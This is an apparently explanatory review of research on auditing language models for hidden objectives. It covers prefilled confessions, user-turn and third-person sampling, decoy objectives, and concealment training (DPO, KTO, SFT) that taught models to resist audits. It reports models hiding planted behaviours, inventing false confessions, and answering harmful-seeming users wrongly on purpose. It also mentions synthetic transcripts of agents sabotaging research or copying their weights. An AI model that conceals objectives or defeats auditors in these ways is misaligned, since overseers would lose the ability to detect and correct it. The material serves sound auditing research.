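The auditor was given the kind of secret to look for, a question that asked for the secret directly, the model's ordinary reply, and whatever a given method had extracted. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the hidden instruction. For the instruction, GPT-4 rated how close the best guess came in meaning.

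| What the auditor saw | Taboo | Secret Side Constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and ordinary reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Also the most useful reading of the model's internal state | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Also the continuation of a prefilled confession | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Also a sampled user turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The figures for Taboo and User Gender are percentages of correct guesses, and those for the Secret Side Constraint are average similarity ratings out of 100.

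User-turn sampling did slightly better than prefilling on all three models. In these tests, the assistant declined to reveal the secret in its last message but suggested that the user could guess it, and the model then wrote the user's guess. The idea is that concealment training teaches the model to keep secrets when it writes as the assistant, but may not affect what it writes as the user.

The User Gender result is the most convincing. There are only two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. A prefill that always led to "female" would also score 50%, because the score is averaged over a male and a female version of the model. The result was 95.5%, which is possible only if the continuations usually gave the correct gender for both versions.

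The Secret Side Constraint result is harder to interpret because the hidden instruction is in the prompt and the original Llama model could already decode some Base64. A prefill that says the instruction "decodes to:" is as much a request to translate the instruction as to reveal it. Giving the original Llama the same prefill would show how much of the 95.9 comes from its existing ability to decode Base64, but Cywiński and colleagues used the original models as controls only for the methods that read internal states.

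### How much depends on the wording

For each model, Cywiński and colleagues wrote ten prefills, tried them on a separate set of questions and used the best one in the main test. The choice hardly mattered for the Secret Side Constraint model, where all ten scored at least 98%, but for the User Gender model the scores ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%.

The prefills for the User Gender model were very similar. Each led up to stating the user's gender and ended just before the word "male" or "female". The most effective one referred to the gender the model had "concluded", and the least effective referred to what its "analysis" showed. The wording doesn't explain why one worked so much better than the other.

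The average over the ten openings was 59%, not much better than a coin toss, so the 95.5% in the main test is a poor guide to what an auditor could expect from a single opening. The researchers could pick the best opening because they knew the secret, but somebody auditing an unfamiliar model has no correct answers to compare the openings against. The gap may be a little smaller than it looks, because the best opening did better in the main test than in the trial, and the others might have improved too.

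An auditor can try many prefills and check whether the continuations agree, or choose prefills that have worked on models with planted secrets. The second approach assumes that a prefill that works on one model will work on another, but in this study even the three models with planted secrets responded very differently to changes in wording.

### Why the Taboo model kept its word

All ten openings failed on the Taboo model in the trial. When Cywiński and colleagues drew 1,000 continuations from their best opening, the model rarely went back to refusing and usually named a wrong word, such as "secret".

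They noticed that the model sometimes gave the right word in another language, so they combined the prefill with a request for the secret word in one of 20 other languages. This worked far better. Without the prefill, the model refused these requests as usual.

They suggest that training had made the English word "gold" very unlikely, so when the prefill got the model to announce a secret, the model produced some other word instead. Training had not suppressed the translations of "gold", so the model could still produce them. If this is right, the prefill fails here for a different reason than it would against a model that has learned to break off and refuse.

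This failure is hard for an auditor to notice because the model gives a clear but false answer. A refusal at least suggests that the model may be hiding something. When the auditor instead asked for a hint in ordinary conversation, it guessed the word from the reply 42% of the time, about ten times as often as with a prefilled confession.

### What a decoy does to a confession

A model can also have a false answer ready. Li and colleagues tested this by giving models a hidden objective in the system prompt and strictly instructing them not to disclose it. In two tasks, the model was a tutor that tried to obtain the user's email address or send them a suspicious link. In the other two, it organised travel and either booked only American Airlines flights despite the higher price or shared someone's location with an outsider indefinitely. They split each objective into three details, such as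 the name of the airline, and counted how many the model revealed under questioning.

They compared two ways of prefilling. In a prefilled turn, an earlier, completed assistant message admits to a secret objective, and the model writes its next reply from the beginning. In a prefilled response, the reply itself begins with the admission, and the model continues it from the words "My secret objective is".

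Across four tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details without a prefill and up to 71% after a prefilled turn. With a prefilled response, it disclosed 100% on every task. GPT-4.1 disclosed nothing without a prefill or after a prefilled turn, and Li and colleagues couldn't test prefilled responses on it because OpenAI's API doesn't accept them. They note that Claude already disclosed more than GPT-4.1 without a prefilled response, so its perfect score may not carry over to other models.

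They then added a decoy to the system prompt, a plausible and innocent second objective that the model could cite if it let slip that it had a secret objective. The share of true details fell by 40 to 48 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Claude mentioned the decoy in 94 to 100% of interrogations, depending on the task. It often completed "My secret objective is" with the decoy and invented details to go with it. In its last answer, it often said it needed to be honest and gave a truthful account.

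The prefill commits the model to naming a secret objective, and any objective that fits can complete the sentence. When the prompt contained only one candidate, the natural continuation was also the true one. When there were two, the decoy had an advantage because the system prompt allowed the model to mention it. The perfect score without a decoy therefore depended partly on the prompt containing no other objective to name. Even an empty prompt doesn't rule out false answers, since Claude Opus 4 seems to have taken its paperclip goal from fiction.

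Repeating the interrogation doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues suggest that an auditor could filter out inventions that vary from run to run by treating details as true if most runs agree on them, but the decoy appeared in nearly every run, so it would pass this test. Continuing the conversation is more promising, because Claude tended to correct itself in its last answer. An auditor who stopped at the first completed sentence would have missed the correction.

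Li and colleagues give no false disclosure rate for the prefilled response, so their results don't show what Claude would have named if it had no secret objective. They also warn that goals a model learns in training may behave differently from goals in its prompt. Claude could read both the objective and the decoy in its prompt, but a model that learned its goal in training has no such text to repeat.

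### Using a prefill only to find leads

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) uses prefills to try to list every topic a model refuses to discuss, including ones nobody would think to test. The method doesn't require believing what the model confesses. A program asks about a sensitive topic and prefills the start of a numbered list of forbidden topics, which the model completes. The program keeps the first ten entries, removes duplicates and starts the next list from a randomly chosen entry in its growing collection.

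A prefill can carry the evaluator's assumptions into the reply, so the program also tests each topic without a prefill. It has the model write six requests related to the topic, then submits them to the model as ordinary questions. If the model refuses at least half the time, the topic goes on the list. An earlier version only prompted the model for its opinion of each topic, which missed refusals that depend on the form of a request, such as refusals to answer questions about the model's personal preferences.

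Rager and colleagues measured how complete the results were by testing the program on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data are public and cover 36 topics. The program found 83% of them. Directly asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 77% and took fewer prompts, so the prefill added very little on this model.

Prefilling made a much bigger difference on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Direct questions turned up the usual forbidden subjects, such as weapons and fraud, but missed the political ones. With prefills, the program also found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and other subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. A model that refuses to discuss a subject may also omit it when asked which subjects it won't discuss.

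Rager and colleagues also used the program to test a commercial product, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the AI company Perplexity had released and said was free of this censorship. Perplexity's own tests had supported the claim, and the new tests confirmed it for the full model. But a compressed version, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save computing power, refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full model discussed freely. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service was running the compressed version, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 2025.

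This approach works well for refusals because anyone can check them. If the model wrongly lists gardening as a forbidden topic, six ordinary questions about gardening will expose the error. A hidden objective is harder to check because it may affect the model's behavior only in rare situations, which an auditor might not know how to create even after the model confesses. Even for refusals, the method doesn't show whether a developer intended them or whether they are a side effect of training on something else.

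### Concealment that nobody planted

Casademunt and colleagues also studied models from Chinese developers, but looked at false statements as well as refusals. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models sometimes refuse, sometimes repeat official claims and occasionally answer correctly. The correct answers show that the models have the information. The developers had their own reasons for training the models to withhold it, so these models are a more realistic test than one that researchers built to keep a secret.

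The researchers assembled 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, choosing questions that Qwen3-32B tended to get wrong. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects, to collect more than 1,500 relevant facts, and had another model verify them. They could then count how many facts each reply stated and how many it contradicted. The honesty score in the table is a 0-to-100 rating of a reply's accuracy and completeness.

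| | Qwen3-32B, no prefill | Qwen3-32B, prefilled | Qwen3-VL-8B, no prefill | Qwen3-VL-8B, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 42.8 | 53.4 | 17.2 | 23.1 |
| Facts mentioned | 44.9% | 52.3% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Replies with a falsehood | 36.6% | 29.0% | 45.4% | 48.3% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 2.2% | 17.6% | 9.0% |

The prefill helped with both models, but much less than with two of the three planted secrets. This may be partly because these prefills began an answer without suggesting that anything was secret, so a censored answer could follow as naturally as a true one. Qwen3-VL-8B also writes out its reasoning even when the software is set to skip that step, which makes prefills less effective.

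On Qwen3-VL-8B, the prefill increased the share of replies that contained a falsehood from 45.4% to 48.3%. The difference is within the margin of error and could be due to the model refusing less often. If refusals count as containing no falsehoods, the share of actual answers that contained one was similar, at about 55% without the prefill and about 53% with it.

When ten replies to each question were pooled, the share of facts that the model contradicted more often than it stated correctly fell from 43.8% to 36.2% with the prefill. This is consistent with the earlier measure, which counts replies containing any falsehood, because pooling compares how often the true and false versions of a fact appear. The prefill was therefore somewhat useful even on this model for an auditor who can sample many replies.

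User-turn sampling, which had worked best on the planted secrets, lowered the honesty score from 42.8 to 37.9 on Qwen3-32B and from 17.2 to 15.5 on Qwen3-VL-8B. The smaller model usually ended the user's message after a few words. The larger one finished the message and then answered it in the same censored way as before. These models' censorship was apparently not limited to the assistant role, so switching roles did not help the auditor.

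Casademunt and colleagues got better results than with ordinary prefills by leaving out the chat template and giving the model a plain document to continue. The document described a censored Chinese AI dodging a question and then introduced the reply of an unbiased AI. This raised the honesty score to 62.9 on Qwen3-32B and 34.8 on Qwen3-VL-8B. On the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528, the score rose from 15.3 to 82.6.

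But the document tells the model that censorship took place and which side is right. That does no harm when the researchers have 1,500 verified facts to check the answers against. An auditor who used a similar document to ask about a hidden objective would have no such facts and could easily get back the story the document suggested.

### Past the refusal to a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues used a single opening bracket as a prefill in a test called Harm Pressure. They gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiple-choice questions in two versions, one neutral and one in which the user seemed to want the answer to harm someone. Claude often refused the harmful version. The options were labelled with letters in brackets, so starting the reply with a bracket pushed the model to choose a letter.

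The bracket fixes the format of the reply in a way that leaves no room for a refusal. Unlike a harmful prefix or a prefilled confession, it contains no agreement to help and no admission, so a developer training a model to recover from replies that start harmfully would have no obvious reason to include it.

The bracket got Claude to answer, but not necessarily correctly. Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that Claude answered correctly in the neutral version and incorrectly in the harmful one, using the bracket both times. Because of this selection, the test can't show how often Claude's answers change this way. Some may also have changed just because the wording did. In the remaining cases, Claude gave the right answer to a neutral user and a wrong one to a user who seemed dangerous.

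Wang and colleagues leave open whether a wrong answer might be the better response when a model can't refuse. An auditor would still want to know that Claude was doing this, but can't tell from the bracket alone. Only the neutral version of the question shows that Claude could have answered correctly.

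## What training against confessions does to prefill audits

The models that Cywiński and colleagues prefilled had learned to withhold their secrets when asked for them. Other researchers have added prefilled confessions to the concealment training, so that the model learns to resist the method an auditor would use. Their results show how far prefilling can fail as an audit method, but they are not evidence about jailbreak training, because the examples in recovery training are harmful answers, not confessions.

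### A secret that still leaked

Anthropic's researchers built the first of these models, the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tries to please reward models. One of the 52 reward-model errors they invented was meant to stop the model from revealing the others. According to the training documents, reward models give extremely low scores to any reply in which a model admits that flaws in training might affect its behaviour. This alone didn't stop the model from mentioning reward models' errors, which it did in 23% of its replies when the researchers asked why it used an unusual style for variable names in its Python code.

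They therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning. Another Claude model wrote interrogations, some with a prefill, to draw out the secret, and the researchers kept those that had worked at least once in four tries on an earlier version of the model. These made up a quarter of the training prompts, and the rest were ordinary requests. A reply could score up to 2 points for exploiting the other invented errors. The score for secrecy ran from 5 for keeping quiet to minus 5 for mentioning the errors, so a disclosure lowered the total by far more than the model could gain in any other way.

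On interrogations the model had not seen in training, the disclosure rate fell from 39% to 3%. The unfinished private note that one audit team had used as a prefill still worked fairly often. Of the continuations, 11% mentioned reward models or training that uses them, another 23% mentioned AI training in some other way, and 16% described specific habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. There is no figure for the same prefill before concealment training, so it isn't clear how much the training weakened it. The training lasted only 100 steps because longer training made the model's replies less coherent. The researchers think more training might have made the model better at keeping its secret.

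A leak of this size was enough for auditors who could check it against training data. The team drew hundreds of continuations and noticed that reward models and an "Oxford study" kept coming up. Searching its sample of the training data for either phrase would have led to the documents about the invented errors, but the team found them slightly sooner by searching for a made-up person's name that appeared in both kinds of training data. The investigation took ten hours of researchers' time. Another team, which could only send the model messages and had no training data, spent more than 70 hours and never found the objective.

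### Sampling in another voice

All of this concealment training applied to what the model writes as the assistant, so Anthropic's researchers also tested two ways of making it write in another voice.

In user-turn sampling, the researchers took nine conversations that open with a question about the model's goals or behaviour, and had the model write both sides of each one 100 times. The user turns revealed something about the reward models' errors in 11 of the 900 transcripts (1.2%), compared with 0.2% for the assistant turns. In third-person sampling, the software leaves out the chat template and the model continues a plain passage about an AI assistant. The passage might mention that the assistant behaves strangely and stop just before giving the cause. Of 500 continuations, 57 (11.4%) contained a disclosure.

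Both figures probably overstate how well the methods work. The model had trained on more than 500,000 documents that explicitly describe the errors, and when the researchers gave it an empty prompt, it disclosed them in 2.4% of samples, twice the rate for user-turn sampling. A model that developed a hidden goal through ordinary training might not have seen any documents describing that goal.

### A replication in which the other voices fail too

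In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt this model on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same input, one preferred and one rejected.

Claude devised the interrogations used to make pairs for concealment training. It sometimes prefilled the model's replies and sometimes worked with a list of the invented errors. The researchers then sampled the model's replies with and without instructions to lie about its objective. If an interrogation included a prefill, they put a planning note before it in the lying version. In the note, the model states that somebody is trying to manipulate it, and that it will disclose nothing but will begin with the interrogator's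 words anyway. Each pair used a concealing reply as the preferred one and a disclosing reply as the rejected one.

DPO makes the following loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −log σ( β × [ log( π_θ(c | x) / π_ref(c | x) ) − log( π_θ(d | x) / π_ref(d | x) ) ] )

x and π_θ mean the same as in the loss for recovery training, c is the concealing reply, d is the disclosing reply, and π_ref gives the model's probabilities before this stage. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when c becomes more probable relative to d than it was before this stage.

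If both replies begin with the same prefill, its probability appears in both halves of the bracket and cancels, leaving only the probability of what follows the prefill, which an auditor relies on. This kind of concealment training works directly on the continuation, unlike shallow safety training.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues ran 100 new three-turn interrogations at each stage of training. Before concealment training, the interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards the disclosure rate was close to zero, even with prefills or advance knowledge of the secret. In one conversation, the user asked why the model gave probabilities both as percentages and as odds. The earlier version's answer attributed this to errors in reward models, while the later version's answer described it as a flexible way of expressing probabilities. The later version still exploited the errors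 about as often as the earlier one, so the training had hidden the behaviour without removing it.

The interrogator in this test was the same system that produced the training examples. It wrote new questions each time, but presumably in much the same style. A prefill written by a human auditor, like the one that worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, would be a harder test.

The other two sampling methods also failed. Both had revealed the objective before concealment training but almost never did afterwards, in 100 runs each. When the plain passage is used to ask why the recipes contain chocolate, the later version's explanation is that the system is trying to satisfy its users.

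For user-turn sampling, this hardly conflicts with the earlier result, since a method that works 1.2% of the time will fail in all of 100 runs about three times in ten. Third-person sampling had worked 11.4% of the time, and a method with that success rate would almost never do so badly, so the two models seem to respond differently to it. Anthropic's researchers had put a special tag in front of the training documents to make the model less likely to reproduce them outside a chat. The replication left the tag out, which should have made third-person sampling easier.

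So concealment learned in the assistant's turn can spread to text that isn't in the assistant's voice. It is unclear why this happened in one model and not the other, because they differ in base model, training method and amount of training. One possible explanation is that the instructions for producing the concealing replies ruled out any mention of reward models or studies about AI. A model could follow such instructions by avoiding the whole subject in every voice, much as the Taboo model seems to have stopped producing one English word.

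### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Results from one or two models may depend on the particular secret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies. Others appear only in certain conditions. For example, one model gives only praise to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

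The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. They then gave each model one of two kinds of concealment training, which produced four models per behaviour.

The examples for concealment training came from interrogations of a different model, a version of Claude told to play PRISM-4 and hide the behaviour. Each interrogation plan ran once without prefills and once with them, and the interrogator had to choose at least one prefill from a list of 15. Whenever a reply revealed the behaviour, another model rewrote it. The rewrite had to keep the prefill word for word and then "complete the thought in an interesting, substantive way" without touching on the behaviour.

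This differs from recovery training, in which the model breaks off and refuses. If the prefill is "My secret is", a reply rewritten along these lines might continue "that I like tidy spreadsheets". The auditor gets a complete confession with the wrong content and no sign of the error. A test that checks only for refusals would miss this kind of prefill resistance.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to produce the rewritten replies. The loss is −log π_θ(c | x), the same loss that recovery training applies to a refusal. SFT makes a disclosure less likely only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible continuations must sum to 1.

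The other method is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), whose name refers to two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It learns from good and bad examples, which don't have to come in pairs. For a reply y, let

r(y) = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

which measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. Leaving aside weights for the two kinds of example, the losses are:

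- concealing reply: 1 − σ( β × (r(y) − z) )
- disclosing reply: 1 − σ( β × (z − r(y)) )

The baseline z reflects how far the whole model has moved from its starting point. The first loss rewards the model for making a concealing reply more likely relative to that baseline, and the second rewards it for making a disclosing reply less likely.

When Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they gave these approximate disclosure rates:

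| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Before concealment training | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9% | 1% |
| Documents | 51% | 2% |

The researchers later found that in about 11% of the KTO training pairs, the preferred text was a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. This had taught the models to continue past the end of their turn and make up the user's next message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. The latest version of *AuditBench* plots the new disclosure rates without giving exact figures, but the order is the same. Models disclose least after KTO and somewhat more after SFT, and those trained on documents disclose more than those trained on conversations. The researchers attribute the lower disclosure after KTO to its explicit penalty on disclosure. That is plausible, though the two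 methods also used different learning rates and selected their examples differently.

The test had 50 questions, each with its own prefill, which the researchers describe as held out from training. But at least seven of the 50 prefills also appear on the list of 15 that the interrogator used to produce the training data, and many of the others are in a similar style, with made-up private notes and system logs. The low rates therefore show that the models resist prefills much like those they were trained on, but are weaker evidence of how they would respond to a different kind. The classifier that scored the replies counted only mentions of the planted behaviour, so an invented secret scored the same as a denial.

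A low disclosure rate doesn't always mean that a model is concealing something, either. Before any concealment training, the models that learned from conversations rarely described their behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), which uses these models for a different purpose, takes this as a sign that they lack introspective access to their behaviour, so they can act on a habit without being able to report it. Prefilling got some of them to confess, so this can't be true of them all, but the others may have had no confession for concealment training to suppress.

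### What an automated auditor found

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues then had an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, audit the models. They told the agent that each model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. The agent could always set system prompts and hold conversations, and in most experiments it had one more tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set.

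In the results announced in March, before the retraining, the agent found the behaviour in about 37% of audits using conversation alone. In the latest version of the benchmark, plain prefilling did no better than conversation, and plain user-turn sampling did only modestly better. The agent also used the tools badly, so concealment training may not be the only reason prefilling didn't help. It often prefilled openings that the model would probably have written anyway. When it had user-turn sampling, it typically tried it five to ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation.

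The researchers therefore built a version of the prefilling tool that leaves less to the agent. A helper model writes 20 or 100 scenarios at once, each with a question, a prefill and sometimes a system prompt, and the agent receives all the replies together. The agent did substantially better with this tool than with conversation alone, so it was partly responsible for the earlier failure.

The improvement doesn't necessarily mean that more models confessed, because the agent succeeds whenever it guesses the behaviour, with or without a confession. The scenarios' questions and system prompts may bring out the behaviour without the prefill, and a batch of 100 replies makes a pattern easier to spot. None of the 13 sets of tools included the same batches without prefills, so the benefit of the prefills themselves is unknown.

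A sampling tool can help an audit without drawing out a confession, as it did with the model that praises Anthropic's staff. The agent rarely found this behaviour through conversation. When it could make the model write batches of user messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and in all 16 of the version trained on conversations, both after SFT concealment training. The imagined users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. User-turn sampling had failed on the replication but remained useful on these models. It pointed to the condition that triggers the behaviour, which a model does not learn to hide just by learning not to admit to the behaviour.

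The hardest models to audit were those that learned their behaviour from conversations and were then trained with KTO. On these models, the agent often did worse with tools that had helped it audit easier models than it did through conversation alone, apparently because the tools gave it little useful information and led it to pursue false leads.

Even large batches of prefills might not help here. At March's disclosure rate of about 1%, a batch of 100 prefilled replies would contain one true confession on average. If the concealment training had worked as intended, many of the other 99 would sound natural. The agent would have no obvious way to pick out the true one. It would have to test each candidate by watching how the model behaves, which is practical for a short list but not for a hundred vague statements.

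The agent still found some of the hidden behaviours in ordinary conversation. Across the benchmark, it reliably recognised flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding, because these appear in the model's replies whether or not it confesses to them. Losing the prefill matters most for behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances, because an auditor needs a hint about what to try.

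KTO may also make the behaviour itself less obvious. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used it on a different set of planted-secret models and found that differences between them shrank substantially. The paper suggests that one way of planting a behaviour had made the models display it too openly, so they were too easy to identify without concealment training. All of AuditBench's models still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. But if KTO made that behaviour weaker, the lack of confessions may not be the only reason the hardest group was so hard.

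### How closely planted secrets resemble real ones

All these models acquired their secrets through fine-tuning on one narrow subject. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that this changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model's internals, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose goals developed gradually throughout training. But few models would accidentally get such thorough practice at resisting interrogation, which may make these models harder to audit. The agent's success rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate its success in a real audit.

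The replication and the main AuditBench results also rest on the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers made a second set of models from the smaller Qwen 3 14B, and these rarely confess either, but the agent's success rates come from the Llama models. After correcting the KTO data, the researchers examined three of the retrained models and found that these models sometimes made up facts about themselves, such as how many parameters PRISM-4 has. The researchers expect this from narrow fine-tuning in general. Such a model could easily make up a secret when a prefill calls for one.

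Finally, the same people planted these secrets and then hid them. The model that rewrote the replies was given a description of the behaviour, so it could remove every trace. A developer could do this to hide a known secret from outside auditors, but not to hide an objective it didn't know the model had. In that case, any resistance to prefilled confessions would have to come from training done for some other purpose.

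## How current models react to words placed in their own turn

Released models already sometimes depart from inserted text, even when the text is harmless and they have nothing to hide. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Wang and colleagues in June 2026, introduced the terms prefill detection and prefill resistance and measured both in eight models. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

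### Questions that safety training leaves alone

A model that abandons a harmful prefix may have noticed that someone else wrote it, or it may be refusing harmful content. Political opinions raise a similar problem, since a model can reject one by reasoning that an assistant like itself wouldn't hold it. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial preferences. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions about everyday choices, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster video games, and the researchers kept 1,527 after removing duplicates.

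The researchers asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions that model answered the same way every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 346 for DeepSeek V3, which had the fewest. Because each model had its own set of questions, comparisons between models are rough.

The researchers inserted text in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** a few sentences of deliberation that lean towards one option and stop mid-sentence.
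- **The start of the answer:** about 25 words that commit to one option and also stop mid-sentence.
- **An earlier turn:** a complete reply that picks one option, after which the user asks for a final answer.

Some of the inserted text argued for the option the model usually chose, and some argued against it. In the main experiment, the tested model wrote this text itself after being instructed to favour a particular option. The style was therefore fairly close to the model's own, which made the text harder to detect than text by a person or another model would usually be.

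The researchers measured resistance by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final choice agreed with the inserted text. They then measured detection by asking the model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

### How often Claude Opus 4.5 noticed and resisted

These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text opposed its usual choice:

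| Place of insertion | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Claude missed most of the insertions, but it never disowned text it had written. It went back to its usual choice 48.6% of the time after inserted reasoning.

Claude often resisted the inserted text partway through a reply. In one example, the text praised colour-coded folders and broke off while comparing them with text labels. Claude finished the sentence in favour of colours, then wrote that it would actually lean towards labels. Of the replies in which Claude resisted, 63% contained a shift like this, marked by a word such as "actually" or "honestly". Claude openly corrected the earlier text in only 27%, and in some of those it still treated the text as its own. In one, it explained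 that its first answer had leaned towards what sounds good socially.

Across all models, places of insertion and directions, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08, which means almost no linear relationship. But this figure compares averages, and four of the eight models hardly ever detected anything, so it could hide a relationship within a single model. The table suggests one for Claude when the insertion was reasoning: it resisted in about two thirds of the cases it detected and in fewer than two fifths of those it missed. When the insertion was the start of an answer, Claude resisted in about one case in five, whether or not it detected the insertion.

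Even where detection and resistance go together, detection may not cause the resistance. The researchers asked the model about tampering only after it had replied, so if it had just reversed its position, it could use the contradiction as a clue. When Claude was allowed to explain its verdict, it cited a contradiction in half of the cases where it had detected an inserted earlier turn.

### Preferences affect resistance, and style affects detection

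Wang and colleagues use odds ratios to report what influenced each measure. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a model departs from inserted text 2% of the time when the text supports its usual choice and 40% when the text opposes it. The odds are 2/98, or about 0.02, in the first case and 40/60, or about 0.67, in the second. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 33. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model departed from the text equally often in both cases.

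For resistance, the actual odds ratios ran from 6.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 32.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the effect was statistically significant in all eight models. This is partly because the researchers kept only questions that a model always answered the same way, so it had little reason to depart from inserted text that gave the same answer. But the result also shows that models don't resist text merely because someone inserted it. They tend to return to what they would normally have answered, which could also stop a prefilled confession from working. In a further test, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted more when its original preference was more consistent, while detection stayed about the same.

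To test the effect of style, the researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Opposing the model's preference multiplied the odds by less than 2. Rephrasing changed resistance only slightly, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

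Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern. Rephrasing made no difference to detection, while opposing the model's preference multiplied the odds of detection by 3.7. The other four models detected too few prefills to compare, so the finding that style drives detection applies only to the Claude models.

Some models that seemed unable to detect inserted text could detect it when the style was absurd enough. Gemma 3 27B disowned 1% of text in capitals with strings of exclamation marks, 33% of text in pirate dialect and 96% of text in cutesy internet baby talk. But Qwen3-coder still accepted more than 95% of the baby talk as its own.

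Closer imitation, by contrast, made inserted text harder to detect. When the researchers supplied five of Claude Opus 4.5's ordinary answers as examples for the inserted text to follow, the model's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, respectively. Its resistance also fell, but by less.

Detection also depended on how the researchers asked. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse when the question didn't mention tampering and much better when it could reason before answering. At best, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning, so it can detect more than the original range of 9% to 35% suggests. A warning about prefills at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also raised the rate at which Claude abandoned a genuine earlier answer from 1% to 12%.

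The figure for inserted reasoning may partly reflect how the researchers inserted it. They couldn't write into Claude's hidden reasoning, so they opened a visible reasoning section in the reply. When Claude explained why it thought someone had tampered with this kind of reply, it cited an unusual structure in 97% of cases. This was mostly the visible reasoning tag, which would not be there if the text were inserted into hidden reasoning.

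### Statements with more at stake

Wang and colleagues also tested 331 more serious questions, some about whether an action was morally acceptable and others about whether the model would endorse a statement, such as one saying that its highest priority was to increase its own power. Inserted text that claims such a goal resembles a prefilled confession much more closely than text that claims a preference for blockbuster games.

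After inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% on the trivial questions to 86.8% on these questions, but it got worse at detecting inserted text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted text it disowns and the share of its own text it claims, fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 493 replies that resisted, Claude almost never identified the text as inserted. When it objected openly, it called the question a test or described the earlier answer as its own mistake.

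Ordinary safety training could account for much of the resistance on the serious questions, a problem the trivial ones avoided. But the results on the serious questions still show that a model can reject nearly everything an inserted passage leads towards while being almost unable to report that the passage was inserted.

### Longer and more realistic transcripts

Evaluators sometimes give a model a transcript in which an AI agent has already begun to misbehave, to see whether the model carries on. Wang and colleagues tested this with 500 synthetic transcripts of misbehaviour such as sabotaging research or agents copying their own parameters without permission. GPT-5.2 did not continue the misbehaviour in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

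When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the earlier messages were its own, it answered no for 88% of the transcripts. Those answers were correct, but they don't show that it can recognise its own work, because a model that always denied bad behaviour would have scored 100%. To measure how often Claude wrongly denies its own messages, the researchers would have needed transcripts in which Claude itself had seriously misbehaved, and these are hard to obtain.

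Tests on harmless tasks could include the model's genuine transcripts as a control. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned other models' work but also most of its own successful solutions. An 88% rate measured without such a control could include many indiscriminate denials.

Averaged over four wordings of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own transcripts from others fairly well on the software problems but was close to guessing on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 did better on the chats. The wording again affected the results, though not always in the same way as before. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason first lowered its accuracy on the software problems from 80% to 52%.

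Two misleading clues explain some of this. The first is success, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if it had solved the problem. When shown a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed to remember the whole thought process behind it.

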